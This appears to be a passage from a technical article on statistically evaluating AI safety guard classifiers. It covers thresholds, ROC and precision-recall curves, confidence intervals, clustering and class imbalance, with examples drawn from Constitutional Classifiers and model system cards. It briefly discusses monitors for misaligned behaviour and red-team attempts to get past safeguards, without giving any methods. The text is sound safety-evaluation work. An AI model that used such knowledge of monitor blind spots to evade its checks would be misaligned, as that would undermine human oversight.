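*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations using almost no extra computation. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, or fewer than one in 100 of those the probe sent on.

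### Choosing a threshold from costs

If someone can say how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, the best threshold minimizes the weighted total of misses and false alarms. In the table, each false alarm counts as 1, and the totals are per million requests, still with one harmful request in 1,000.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 20 | Cost if a miss counts 100 | Cost if a miss counts 500 |
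|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 150 | 49,950 | 52,950 | 64,950 | 124,950 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 9,990 | 15,990 | 39,990 | 159,990 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 999 | 10,999 | 50,999 | 250,999 |
| 0.9 | 850 | 200 | 17,200 | 85,200 | 425,200 |
| Never flag | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

For example, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the weighted error total at 0.5 is 300 × 100 + 9,990 = 39,990, the lowest in its column. The best threshold is 0.7 if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and 0.3 if it is as bad as 500. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 200 more harmful requests and adds 8,991 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 45 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering it further to 0.3 is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 266 times as bad. A rough estimate of this ratio is therefore enough, since 0.5 is the best choice anywhere between 45 and 266.

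Such a table is unnecessary if the guard's scores are calibrated to real traffic. Suppose a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and count a false alarm as a loss of 1. Flagging a request that has a probability s of being harmful avoids an expected loss of k × s and adds an expected loss of 1 − s. Flagging is therefore better when s is above 1 / (1 + k), which is about 1% for k = 100. Total accuracy weights both errors equally (k = 1), which gives a threshold of 50%.

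Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) chooses thresholds using explicit weights of 5 for the miss rate, 2 for the false-alarm rate on difficult benign prompts, and 50 for the false-alarm rate from "overtriggering". These weights apply to rates, and benign requests far outnumber harmful ones, so the weights of 50 and 5 do not make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a one-percentage-point rise in the overtriggering rate adds 9,990 false alarms per million requests, while a ten-point rise in the miss rate adds 100 misses. Under these weights, the two changes are equally bad, so one miss counts about as much as 100 false alarms. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, one miss would count about as much as 1,000 false alarms.

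The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it. For most users that is better than a refusal, which makes a lower threshold easier to justify. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. It kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable at cyberattacks, so a missed harmful request could do more damage.

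*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* gives the most developed recent argument for evaluating by cost. Its survey used Claude 3.5 Haiku to read 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common metric at two of them. The critique objects to fixed-threshold metrics because they assume the costs are known exactly, when people usually know only a range. It proposes averaging the cost over that range instead.

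The Brier score, the mean squared difference between a guard's score and the true label (0 or 1), already does something similar. It equals the average loss over all possible ratios of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm, if each decision uses the threshold that suits the ratio. Medical statisticians have objected that no doctor would consider most of these ratios, and have proposed a version restricted to the plausible range. The objection also applies to safety. If a miss is between 20 and 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant thresholds run from 0.5% to 4.8%, which is about 4% of the range that the Brier score averages over.

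This approach assumes that prevalence stays fixed and that flagging one request doesn't affect the decision on another. The second assumption fails for a team that can read only 5,000 requests. For such a fixed quota, the critique lists precision or recall among the top-scoring items as suitable measures.

### ROC and precision-recall curves

When nobody has chosen a threshold, evaluators often compare guards across all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Joining version 2's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.92.

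The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Random scores give a precision equal to the prevalence, so the baseline is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 in traffic with one harmful request in 1,000. A common way to calculate the area under the curve is to weight the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there. For version 2 this gives 0.78 at the test set's prevalence and 0.20 at one in 1,000, though the guard and its ROC curve are the same in both cases.

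Many researchers recommend the precision-recall curve for rare classes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a small example of a classifier with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. On ten positive and ten negative items, its precision is 60%. On five positive and 15 negative items, precision falls to 33%, but accuracy and the point on the ROC plot do not change. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that people tend to misread ROC plots of imbalanced data, and that a precision-recall plot predicts how a classifier will perform in future. That prediction holds only if the test set has the same prevalence as real use. They say the two should ideally match, but that the true prevalence is usually unknown.

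Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue the opposite. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 items at three levels of imbalance, 1,000 times each. The ROC areas stayed the same and always ranked the classifiers correctly, while the precision-recall areas changed drastically. Subtracting the baseline or dividing by it didn't fix this, because the size of the change depends on the classifier. In their view, the ROC curve loses no information, since anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from it. That is correct, but a reader who sees only the area under the curve can't make the calculation.

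McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, go further and reject the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better for imbalanced data. They show that both areas can be written as averages over the same thresholds, namely the scores of the harmful items:

ROC area = 1 − average of (false-alarm rate)

Precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of (false-alarm rate / share of items flagged)

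The second formula divides by the share of items flagged, so false alarms count for more at high thresholds, where the guard flags little. In real use, version 2 flags 0.15% of requests at a threshold of 0.7 and 5.1% at 0.3, so the same false-alarm rate has about 34 times as much weight at 0.7 as at 0.3. Suppose a benign item scores just above a harmful one, and a new version of the guard swaps them. The ROC area rises by the same amount whatever the two scores are, but the precision-recall area rises more if they are high. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how imbalanced the data are. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models without a particular use in mind and for uses where misses are very harmful, and the precision-recall area where false alarms are the worse error and fairness between groups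 isn't a concern.

The fairness condition exists because the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and McDermott and colleagues repeatedly picked the best of 15 random reorderings of the scores. Picking by ROC area improved the ranking in both groups, while picking by precision-recall area improved it in the first group and worsened it in the second. On four real datasets, the results showed the expected bias where prevalence differed more between groups, and were mixed where it was similar. If a guard model's test data has a lower share of harmful prompts in Swahili than in English, choosing a model by precision-recall area could lead to worse performance in Swahili.

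McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeat the claim about imbalance. Of these, 167 cite nothing for it, and 135 cite only papers that don't make it. Despite this criticism, others still recommend the precision-recall curve. Liu and colleagues say it is often more informative for skewed data, because a large number of false alarms can still be a low false-alarm rate when there are many benign items. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area for its own task because the task requires limiting the share of flags that are false alarms, and a low false-alarm rate doesn't ensure that.

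McDermott and colleagues are right that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer the precision-recall area. Their advice to use the ROC area when misses are much worse than false alarms is less convincing for guard models, because it assumes that the chosen threshold will be low. When harmful prompts are rare, the best threshold can still be high. The calculation above treated a miss as being as bad as 100 false alarms, and the best threshold still had a false-alarm rate of only 1%. Yet 96% of version 2's ROC area comes from false-alarm rates above 5%, which no one would accept under that weighting. A precision-recall area calculated on a test set with 10% harmful prompts isn't a good guide either, because precision in real traffic is so different. It is safest to publish the curve itself, or a table of recall and false-alarm rates at several thresholds.

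### Recall at a fixed low false-alarm rate

An alternative is to fix the false-alarm rate at the highest level acceptable for the product and report recall at that rate. Version 2's recall is 50% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

The case for reporting recall at a low false-alarm rate is strongest when catching a few harmful items with confidence matters more than having a slight advantage on every item. Suppose one detector scores 10% of harmful items above every benign item and scores the rest at random, while another is slightly better than chance on every item. Both can have a ROC area of 0.55, but the first catches 10% of harmful items with no false alarms, while the second catches almost none at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Detectors with ROC areas close to 0.99 can also differ widely in recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, because rates below that contribute at most 0.001 to the area.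 Researchers who study privacy attacks on machine-learning models have met this problem and report recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1% and even 0.001%, often with ROC curves on logarithmic axes. The same reasoning applies to detectors of deceptive or misaligned behaviour, where single rare events matter a great deal.

The drawback is that the resulting threshold is noisy. With the running example's 1,800 benign prompts, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about two false alarms, so one or two odd prompts determine the threshold and therefore the recall. A guard with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise no false alarms on such a set about one time in six.

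The number of benign items needed depends on the claim:

| Claim about the false-alarm rate | Benign items needed |
|---|---|
| It is below 0.1% (95% confidence) | About 3,000, with no false alarms among them |
| It is 0.1%, give or take half | About 15,000 |
| It is 0.1%, give or take a fifth | About 96,000 |

The first row follows from the "rule of three": if n trials produce no events, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The other rows are based on needing about 15 and 96 false alarms. The items should be separate from those used to set the threshold, and their labels have to be very accurate. If 1% of the "benign" prompts are really harmful and the guard flags half of these, its false-alarm rate will appear to be at least 0.5%, even if it never flags a prompt that is really benign.

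A compromise is to average recall over a range of low false-alarm rates. Richardson and colleagues do this for rates up to 10%, but at a 10% rate a guard would raise 99,900 false alarms per million requests in the running example. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that rates from 0.1% to 1% count as much as rates from 1% to 10%. They found recall at a single rate too noisy and the ordinary ROC area unreliable at low rates.

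### Hard test sets and real traffic

All these predictions assume that error rates from the test set hold in real use. They often don't, because developers fill test sets with difficult items. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text guards had block rates 87 and 80 percentage points higher on harmful prompts than on ordinary benign ones, but only 22 and 71 points higher than on benign prompts chosen to be hard. This difference, called Youden's J, doesn't change with prevalence but does change with the difficulty of the items. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which covers the first generation of Anthropic's system, reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and on 26% of those in GPQA, which has much harder science questions.

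Hard harmful items have a similar effect on scores for a model's own answers. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on the Production Benchmarks don't represent average traffic. It gives the same warning about its tests for users under 18 and its fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI also ran the Production Benchmarks without the safeguards that its products add around the model, so the scores describe the model alone.

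Building a test from an older model's failures also puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of prompts, but on different ones. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first model scores zero and the second could get a perfect score. OpenAI says it expected earlier models to score lower on its jailbreak prompts because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat those models.

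*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports figures from real traffic that are very different from those on hard test sets. Its final system ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, and flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first-generation system. Cunningham and colleagues had also set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% each of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In production, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%. Even a sample of real, apparently benign conversations therefore predicted production rates only roughly, and two systems with the same rate on the sample differed by a factor of almost two in use.

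A flag rate can include correct flags as well as false alarms. The paper defines the 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, whereas Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is small if nearly all queries are harmless. Even if every flag was wrong, the false-alarm rate was only about 0.05%, so the flag rate sets an upper limit without anyone labeling queries. It doesn't measure misses, since a system that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero. The paper's evidence on misses comes from people paid to attack the system, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

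Flag rates also need a unit, such as queries or sessions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared directly with a per-query rate of 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries. If each session had 20 queries and each query were flagged independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries. Fable 5's classifiers also cover much more, including cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry.

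In the running example, the flag rate in live traffic would be the best check on the predictions for version 2. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, version 2 should flag about 1.07% of real requests. Suppose it flags only 0.12%. The false-alarm rate in traffic is then at most 0.12%, so the benign test prompts must have been harder than ordinary requests. If recall is still 70% and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the false-alarm rate is about 0.05% and precision is 58% instead of the predicted 6.5%. The developer would still have to label some flagged requests to confirm this, because catching fewer harmful requests and raising more false alarms could produce the same flag rate.

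## How much a small category can show

The running example has 1,800 benign prompts but only 60 about self-harm and 20 about weapons. Version 2 caught 8 of the 20 weapons prompts, but it might easily catch 5 or 11 of another 20 like them. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true accuracy, meaning the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar prompts. If the method is sound, about 95% of such intervals contain the true accuracy.

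| Category | Prompts | Version 1 | 95% interval | Version 2 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,800 | 95% | 93.9% to 95.9% | 99% | 98.4% to 99.4% |
| Fraud | 120 | 80% | 72% to 86% | 85% | 78% to 90% |
| Self-harm | 60 | 80% | 68% to 88% | 50% | 38% to 62% |
| Weapons | 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% | 40% | 22% to 61% |
| Total | 2,000 | 93.4% | 92.2% to 94.4% | 96.1% | 95.2% to 96.9% |

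Total accuracy has a margin of about one point either way, while accuracy on weapons has a margin of almost 20. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the total, with 100 times as many prompts as the weapons category, would have an interval about ten times narrower even at the same accuracy. Accuracy also varies less by chance near 100% than near 50%. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022) warn in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* that a large test set can still contain very few items of a rare class, and that the resulting uncertainty can easily exceed the differences between classifiers.

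These are Wilson intervals. If a is the observed accuracy, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

Centre = (a + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

Half-width = (z/(2n)) × √(4n × a(1 − a) + z²) / (1 + z²/n)

For version 1 on weapons, a is 0.7 and n is 20, which gives a centre of 66.8% and a half-width of 18.7 points. The centre is closer to 50% than the observed accuracy is, as if the guard had given about two more right answers and two more wrong ones.

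### Why the usual formula fails

Most evaluators who report intervals use a simpler formula:

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

The 95% interval a ± 1.96√(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the number of prompts, relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With 20 results the approximation can be poor, especially when the true accuracy is near 0% or 100%, because the distribution is then lopsided. The formula also uses the observed accuracy to estimate how much the results vary. If a guard model gets all 20 prompts right, a(1 − a) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it gets 19 right, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. A Wilson interval contains every possible true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed accuracy, with the standard error calculated from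 that possible true accuracy instead of the observed one. It runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers and from 76% to 99% for 19.

Guards and models often score close to 100% on a harm category, where the simple formula is worst. Suppose a guard's true accuracy on weapons is 95%. It will get all 20 prompts right 36% of the time, and each time the simple interval will wrongly exclude 95%. Across all possible scores, the simple interval contains the true value only 64% of the time, compared with 92% for the Wilson interval.

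Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets from each at four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method, was wider than necessary.

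They recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For the Bayesian interval, the evaluator starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results, which gives a Beta distribution with parameters (1 + right answers) and (1 + wrong answers). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For version 2 on weapons it runs from 22% to 62%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The Bayesian approach also works for scores that are not simple averages, such as F1. The evaluator adds one to each cell of the confusion matrix, draws a few thousand plausible matrices from the corresponding distribution, and calculates F1 for each. The interval for F1 is roughly 0.65 to 0.75 for version 1 and 0.73 to 0.82 for version 2.

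Miller (2024) recommends the simple formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and the choice of formula hardly matters for a benchmark with thousands of questions. But Bowyer and colleagues point out that a benchmark's overall size doesn't justify using the formula on its parts. The formula's shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is tolerable, but its failures at 20 questions and high accuracy are not. The Wilson interval is no harder to compute, so there is little reason to use the simple formula for a category.

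None of these intervals accounts for errors in the labels or in a judge's scores. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that running statistics directly on a judge's scores produces too many false findings, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Arawjo proposes estimating the judge's bias from a smaller set of human labels, but Arawjo's software requires at least 15. For a category of 20 prompts, it is easier to have people grade all 20.

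### When there are no failures

A perfect score on a small category leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. If a guard's true miss rate is r, the chance that it catches all of n harmful prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time solves:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is the rule of three, which the previous section used for false alarms. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

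| Prompts, all handled correctly | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

A model that refuses all ten requests in a SORRY-Bench category might still comply with about a quarter of similar requests, so a category score of 100% means little unless the developer also reports the number of prompts.

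### How many prompts a category needs

Rearranging the simple formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen margin. It is accurate enough for planning, as long as the expected accuracy isn't close to 0% or 100%:

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / margin²

| Expected accuracy | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |
| 80% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 35 | 139 | 865 |

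Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. In the running example, self-harm makes up 3% of the test set, so a set with the same mix would need 8,200 prompts to contain 246 about self-harm. This is the main practical reason to oversample rare categories.

More prompts are necessary if the developer wants to show that accuracy exceeds a required minimum. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for this. For independent prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, it becomes:

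n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × a(1 − a) / (a − minimum)²

If the true accuracy on self-harm is 80% and the minimum is 75%, the developer needs 396 prompts. With 246, the chance of showing that the guard meets the minimum is only about 62%.

### Prompts that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each prompt provides separate information, but near-copies, translations and paraphrases of one request don't. Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster.

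The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters, and 1 if every item in a cluster has the same result. With m items in each cluster, the variance of the score grows by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the 60 self-harm prompts are 20 requests in three wordings each. Version 1 catches 14 requests in all three wordings, three in two wordings, and three in none. That is still 48 of 60, but ρ is about 0.7, so the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. The 60 prompts carry about as much information as 25 independent ones, and the interval widens from 68%–88% to 61%–91%. Adding more paraphrases would hardly help, because at this ρ, 20 requests can never carry more information than 20 / 0.7, or about 29, independent prompts.

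The correlation ρ varies widely between datasets. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a ρ of 0.74 among mathematics problems generated from the same template, but about 0.04 among programming tasks from the same code repository. Even a low ρ matters when clusters are large, since 20 tasks per repository give a design effect of about 1.7.

Qiu also tested one small model on many different selections of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent had almost the same width in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% with ten. Safety prompts may be more or less alike than these problems, but many safety datasets also fill out a category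 by varying a few templates.

Miller found a similar effect for translations. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500 items. For an Anthropic model, the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one that assumed independence, so the 2,500 items gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. To calculate the correct standard error, the evaluator sums the items' deviations from the overall score within each cluster (here, the translations of one question), squares each sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of items.

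Repeated runs of one prompt also form a cluster. Running the 20 weapons prompts 50 times each would give 1,000 results, but still only 20 prompts. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each prompt and treating the average as one result. This removes some of the randomness in the model's answers, but not the randomness in which prompts are in the test. In Miller's example, where the probability of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, four runs per prompt halve the variance, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. In that example, 20 prompts run many times would give at most the precision of 60 prompts run once each.

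Hong and colleagues simulated 50 to 200 clusters of 100 to 300 items each to study how clustering affects F1, MCC and other scores based on the confusion matrix. When results within a cluster were strongly and evenly correlated, 95% intervals that ignored clustering often contained the true value in only 20% to 40% of simulations. Intervals that accounted for clustering contained it in about 91% to 95%.

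Those intervals did much worse when the positive class was rare. With a prevalence of 1%, strong correlation and 25 clusters, the interval for F1 contained the true value as little as 41% of the time. With 200 clusters, or about 40,000 items, it still contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Someone who tests a guard on many messages from a few users could face the same problem.

Hong and colleagues used real data to test whether a model that recognises physical activities from phone sensors had a macro F1 above 0.755. When they treated all recordings as independent, its score of 0.774 was strong evidence that it did. But the recordings came from only 25 people. Allowing for this made the standard error five times as large, and the evidence was no longer convincing.

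Methods that estimate the correlation from the test itself need a reasonable number of clusters, which a small category may not have. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the programming tasks, this brought coverage to 94% or 95%, even when all 40 tasks in a test came from one repository. The developer in the running example could estimate ρ from version 1 and use it for version 2, though Qiu found that ρ differs between systems. The estimate should come from results within one harm category, because differences between categories would otherwise look like clustering.

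### Averages that depend on a tiny category

Total accuracy, the macro average and a weighted total are all sums of category accuracies multiplied by weights. If the prompts are independent, they share one formula for the variance:

Variance = sum over categories of (weight² × a(1 − a) / n)

The macro average gives each of the four categories in the running example a weight of 25%. Weapons has only 1% of the prompts, so two or three weapons prompts can move the macro average by several points. Version 1's macro average is 81.25%, with a margin of 5.9 points, compared with 1.1 points for its total accuracy. Weapons accounts for 72% of the macro average's variance. Adding 80 weapons prompts would cut the margin to 3.8 points, while adding thousands of benign prompts would barely change it.

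With an oversampled test set, each group is weighted by its share of real traffic. In the earlier example of 100,000 logged prompts, annotators checked 500 prompts that a keyword filter had marked and 500 that it had not. They found 100 self-harm prompts in the first group and one in the second, which gives an estimated prevalence of 0.6% after weighting.

The marked group has a weight of 0.02 and the unmarked group 0.98. The formula gives the estimate a standard error of 0.2 points, and about 97% of the variance comes from the unmarked group. Even that understates the uncertainty, because the normal approximation fails for a rate based on one prompt. The Wilson interval for 1 in 500 is 0.04% to 1.1%, which puts overall prevalence anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.5%. Labelling more of the marked prompts would do almost nothing to narrow this range. (Qiu gives a fuller formula that also allows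 for clusters and for groups in which annotators label a large share of the items.)

### Borrowing from other categories

When a category is small and more prompts are unavailable, evaluators can use results from other categories to improve the estimate. This is partial pooling. The estimate is a compromise between the category's own accuracy and a prediction, which in the simplest version is the average of all the categories:

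Estimate = w × own accuracy + (1 − w) × prediction

w = A / (A + s²)

Here s² is the variance of the category's own score due to chance, and A is the variance of the true accuracies around the prediction. A large category has a small s², so its estimate stays close to its own score, while a small category's estimate moves towards the prediction. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related model that shares information only between subdomains of the same domain.

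In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024), Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues tested partial pooling on question-answering benchmarks with 40 to more than 200 topics. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, partial pooling had a 30% lower mean squared error than each topic's own score, and its intervals were 20% narrower on average. Partial pooling did worse than the topics' own scores on one set of text-generation tasks, where the predictions were poor.

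Partial pooling is risky for safety because it can hide a category that really is much worse than the rest. Suppose the developer tests version 2 on many more harm categories and finds that their true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Partial pooling would then raise the estimate for weapons from 40% to 62% and for self-harm from 50% to 59%. Weapons would have a higher estimate than self-harm despite its lower score, only because it has fewer prompts.

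These adjustments are reasonable if weapons and self-harm are ordinary categories that scored poorly by chance. They are badly wrong if version 2 has a specific weakness on weapons, a problem that per-category results should reveal. Fogliato and colleagues judge the method by its average error over all topics, so small improvements on many topics can outweigh a large error on one. The method is therefore useful for estimating typical performance, but it can miss failures in individual categories.

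An evaluator can reduce the risk by reporting both the separate and the pooled estimate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices who used a language model with novices who used only the internet. It fitted one statistical model that treated its five tasks separately and another that partially pooled them. In the running example, the gap between the separate estimate of 40% and the pooled estimate of 62% would be a reason to read the 12 missed prompts and write more weapons prompts. If version 2 also caught 40% of a set of 100 weapons prompts, the pooled estimate would fall to 48%.

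## Models and prompts fitted to the dominant class

In the running example, version 2 of the guard model does worse than version 1 on self-harm and weapons prompts. More test prompts would give a better estimate of these losses but wouldn't explain them. A common cause is that benign items dominate the training data, the examples in the model's prompt, or the data a developer uses to compare candidate models. Any of these can produce a model that labels items benign too readily.

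### How fine-tuning favours the common label

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples. For each prompt, the model assigns probabilities to "harmful" and "benign", and training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is usually the average of −ln(probability of the correct label). Suppose 10% of the training prompts are harmful and the model starts by giving each label 50%.

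1. The quickest way to reduce the loss is to make "benign" more likely for every prompt, which helps with nine prompts in ten. Giving "harmful" a probability of 10% whatever the text cuts the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33.
2. Further progress depends on features of the text that distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. The model now starts from odds of 9 to 1 against harm, so it needs fairly strong evidence before "harmful" passes 50%.
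3. Small categories contribute little to the average. If 1% of the training prompts are about weapons, the model can do badly on them with little effect on the loss, and it has few examples from which to learn what they look like.

The starting odds in step 2 are correct if 10% of real prompts are harmful, and a developer can offset them by lowering the threshold. Step 3 is harder to fix because a model that hasn't learned to recognise weapons prompts will score many of them below benign prompts, so no threshold separates the two. *Large Language Models are Good Relational Learners* (2025) describes a similar result for language models trained on database tables. On tasks where as few as 4% of the training examples were positive, the models usually had very high accuracy but a low ROC area, meaning they ranked positive cases poorly.

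### The Tennessee crash-severity study

In *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee*, Saroj, Govindu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify the severity of road crashes from text descriptions. Tennessee's records cover 624,392 crashes over three years, of which 78.5% caused no apparent injury and 0.5% were fatal. The researchers trained separate models on a random sample, a sample spread evenly over counties, and a sample with equal numbers of crashes at each of five severity levels, then tested each model on unseen crashes from its own sample. The majority baselines in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

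| Sample | Fatal crashes in training | Fatal crashes in test | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Weighted F1 | Macro F1 | Fatal-crash F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 69 | 10 | 78.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% | 46.8% | 17.4% |
| By county | 149 | 22 | 78.1% | 79.1% | 80.1% | 46.3% | 26.7% |
| Balanced severity | 2,302 | 493 | 20.0% | 58.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 65.9% |

The random and county models have a weighted F1 of about 80%, but their accuracy is only 2.6 and 1.0 points higher, respectively, than if they always answered "no apparent injury".

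Fatal-crash F1 was 17.4% without balanced training data and 65.9% with it, but Saroj and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to balancing because the test sets differ. With ten fatal crashes in the test set, an F1 of 17.4% could mean, for example, that the model found two of them and raised 11 false alarms. In that case, finding one more would have raised F1 to 25%.

F1 also depends on prevalence, and fatal crashes make up 20% of the balanced test set but 0.3% of the random one. If the balanced model's precision and recall on fatal crashes are both 65.9% on the balanced test set, its fatal-crash F1 on the random test set would be about 5% with false alarms at the same rate on all non-fatal crashes, or about 34% with false alarms only on serious-injury crashes. It could therefore do worse or better than the random model on the same crashes. Even a shared test set wouldn't isolate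 the effect of balance, because the balanced model also trained on 33 times as many fatal crashes.

### Skewed training data without labels

Balancing a training set requires labels, which developers may not have. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for getting correct judgments from a language model without labels for the task. One method, contrast-consistent search, gives the model two versions of each statement, one with "yes" appended and one with "no". It then looks for a direction in the model's internal activations along which the two versions get confident, opposite values.

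One experiment tested how well different methods ranked safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from the training set had a ROC area above 0.75. The only method that exceeded 0.75 had learned from labelled comparisons of numbers instead, so the skew couldn't affect it. Its ROC area was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Contrast-consistent search had reached 0.75 with the 8B model on balanced data. Adjusting the threshold would not fix these results, because ROC area doesn't depend on the threshold.

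The other experiment used solutions to school mathematics problems and varied the share of correct ones from 0% to 100%. Contrast-consistent search did significantly worse when every training solution was correct than when half were. When every solution was incorrect, it did about as well as on balanced data, or better. The second result surprised the researchers because the method subtracts the average activation of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions. If every solution is wrong, every "yes" is false and every "no" is true, so the subtraction should also remove the information about truth.

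The effect of skew is therefore hard to predict, but the data that hurt results in this study were mostly safe or mostly correct, as safety teams' data usually are. The study covers only Llama 3.1 models and no fine-tuning methods. It also used test labels to decide which end of some directions meant "true", which a developer without labels couldn't do.

### Few-shot prompts and majority-label bias

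A few-shot prompt contains several labelled examples followed by the item to classify. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) first showed in *Calibrate Before Use* that the labels of these examples can bias the answer. They gave a version of GPT-3 four labelled film-review sentences and found that it mostly predicted whichever label was more common among them, although the test set was balanced. They called this majority-label bias. The order of the examples also affected the model's predictions, and it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time after three positive examples followed by a negative one.

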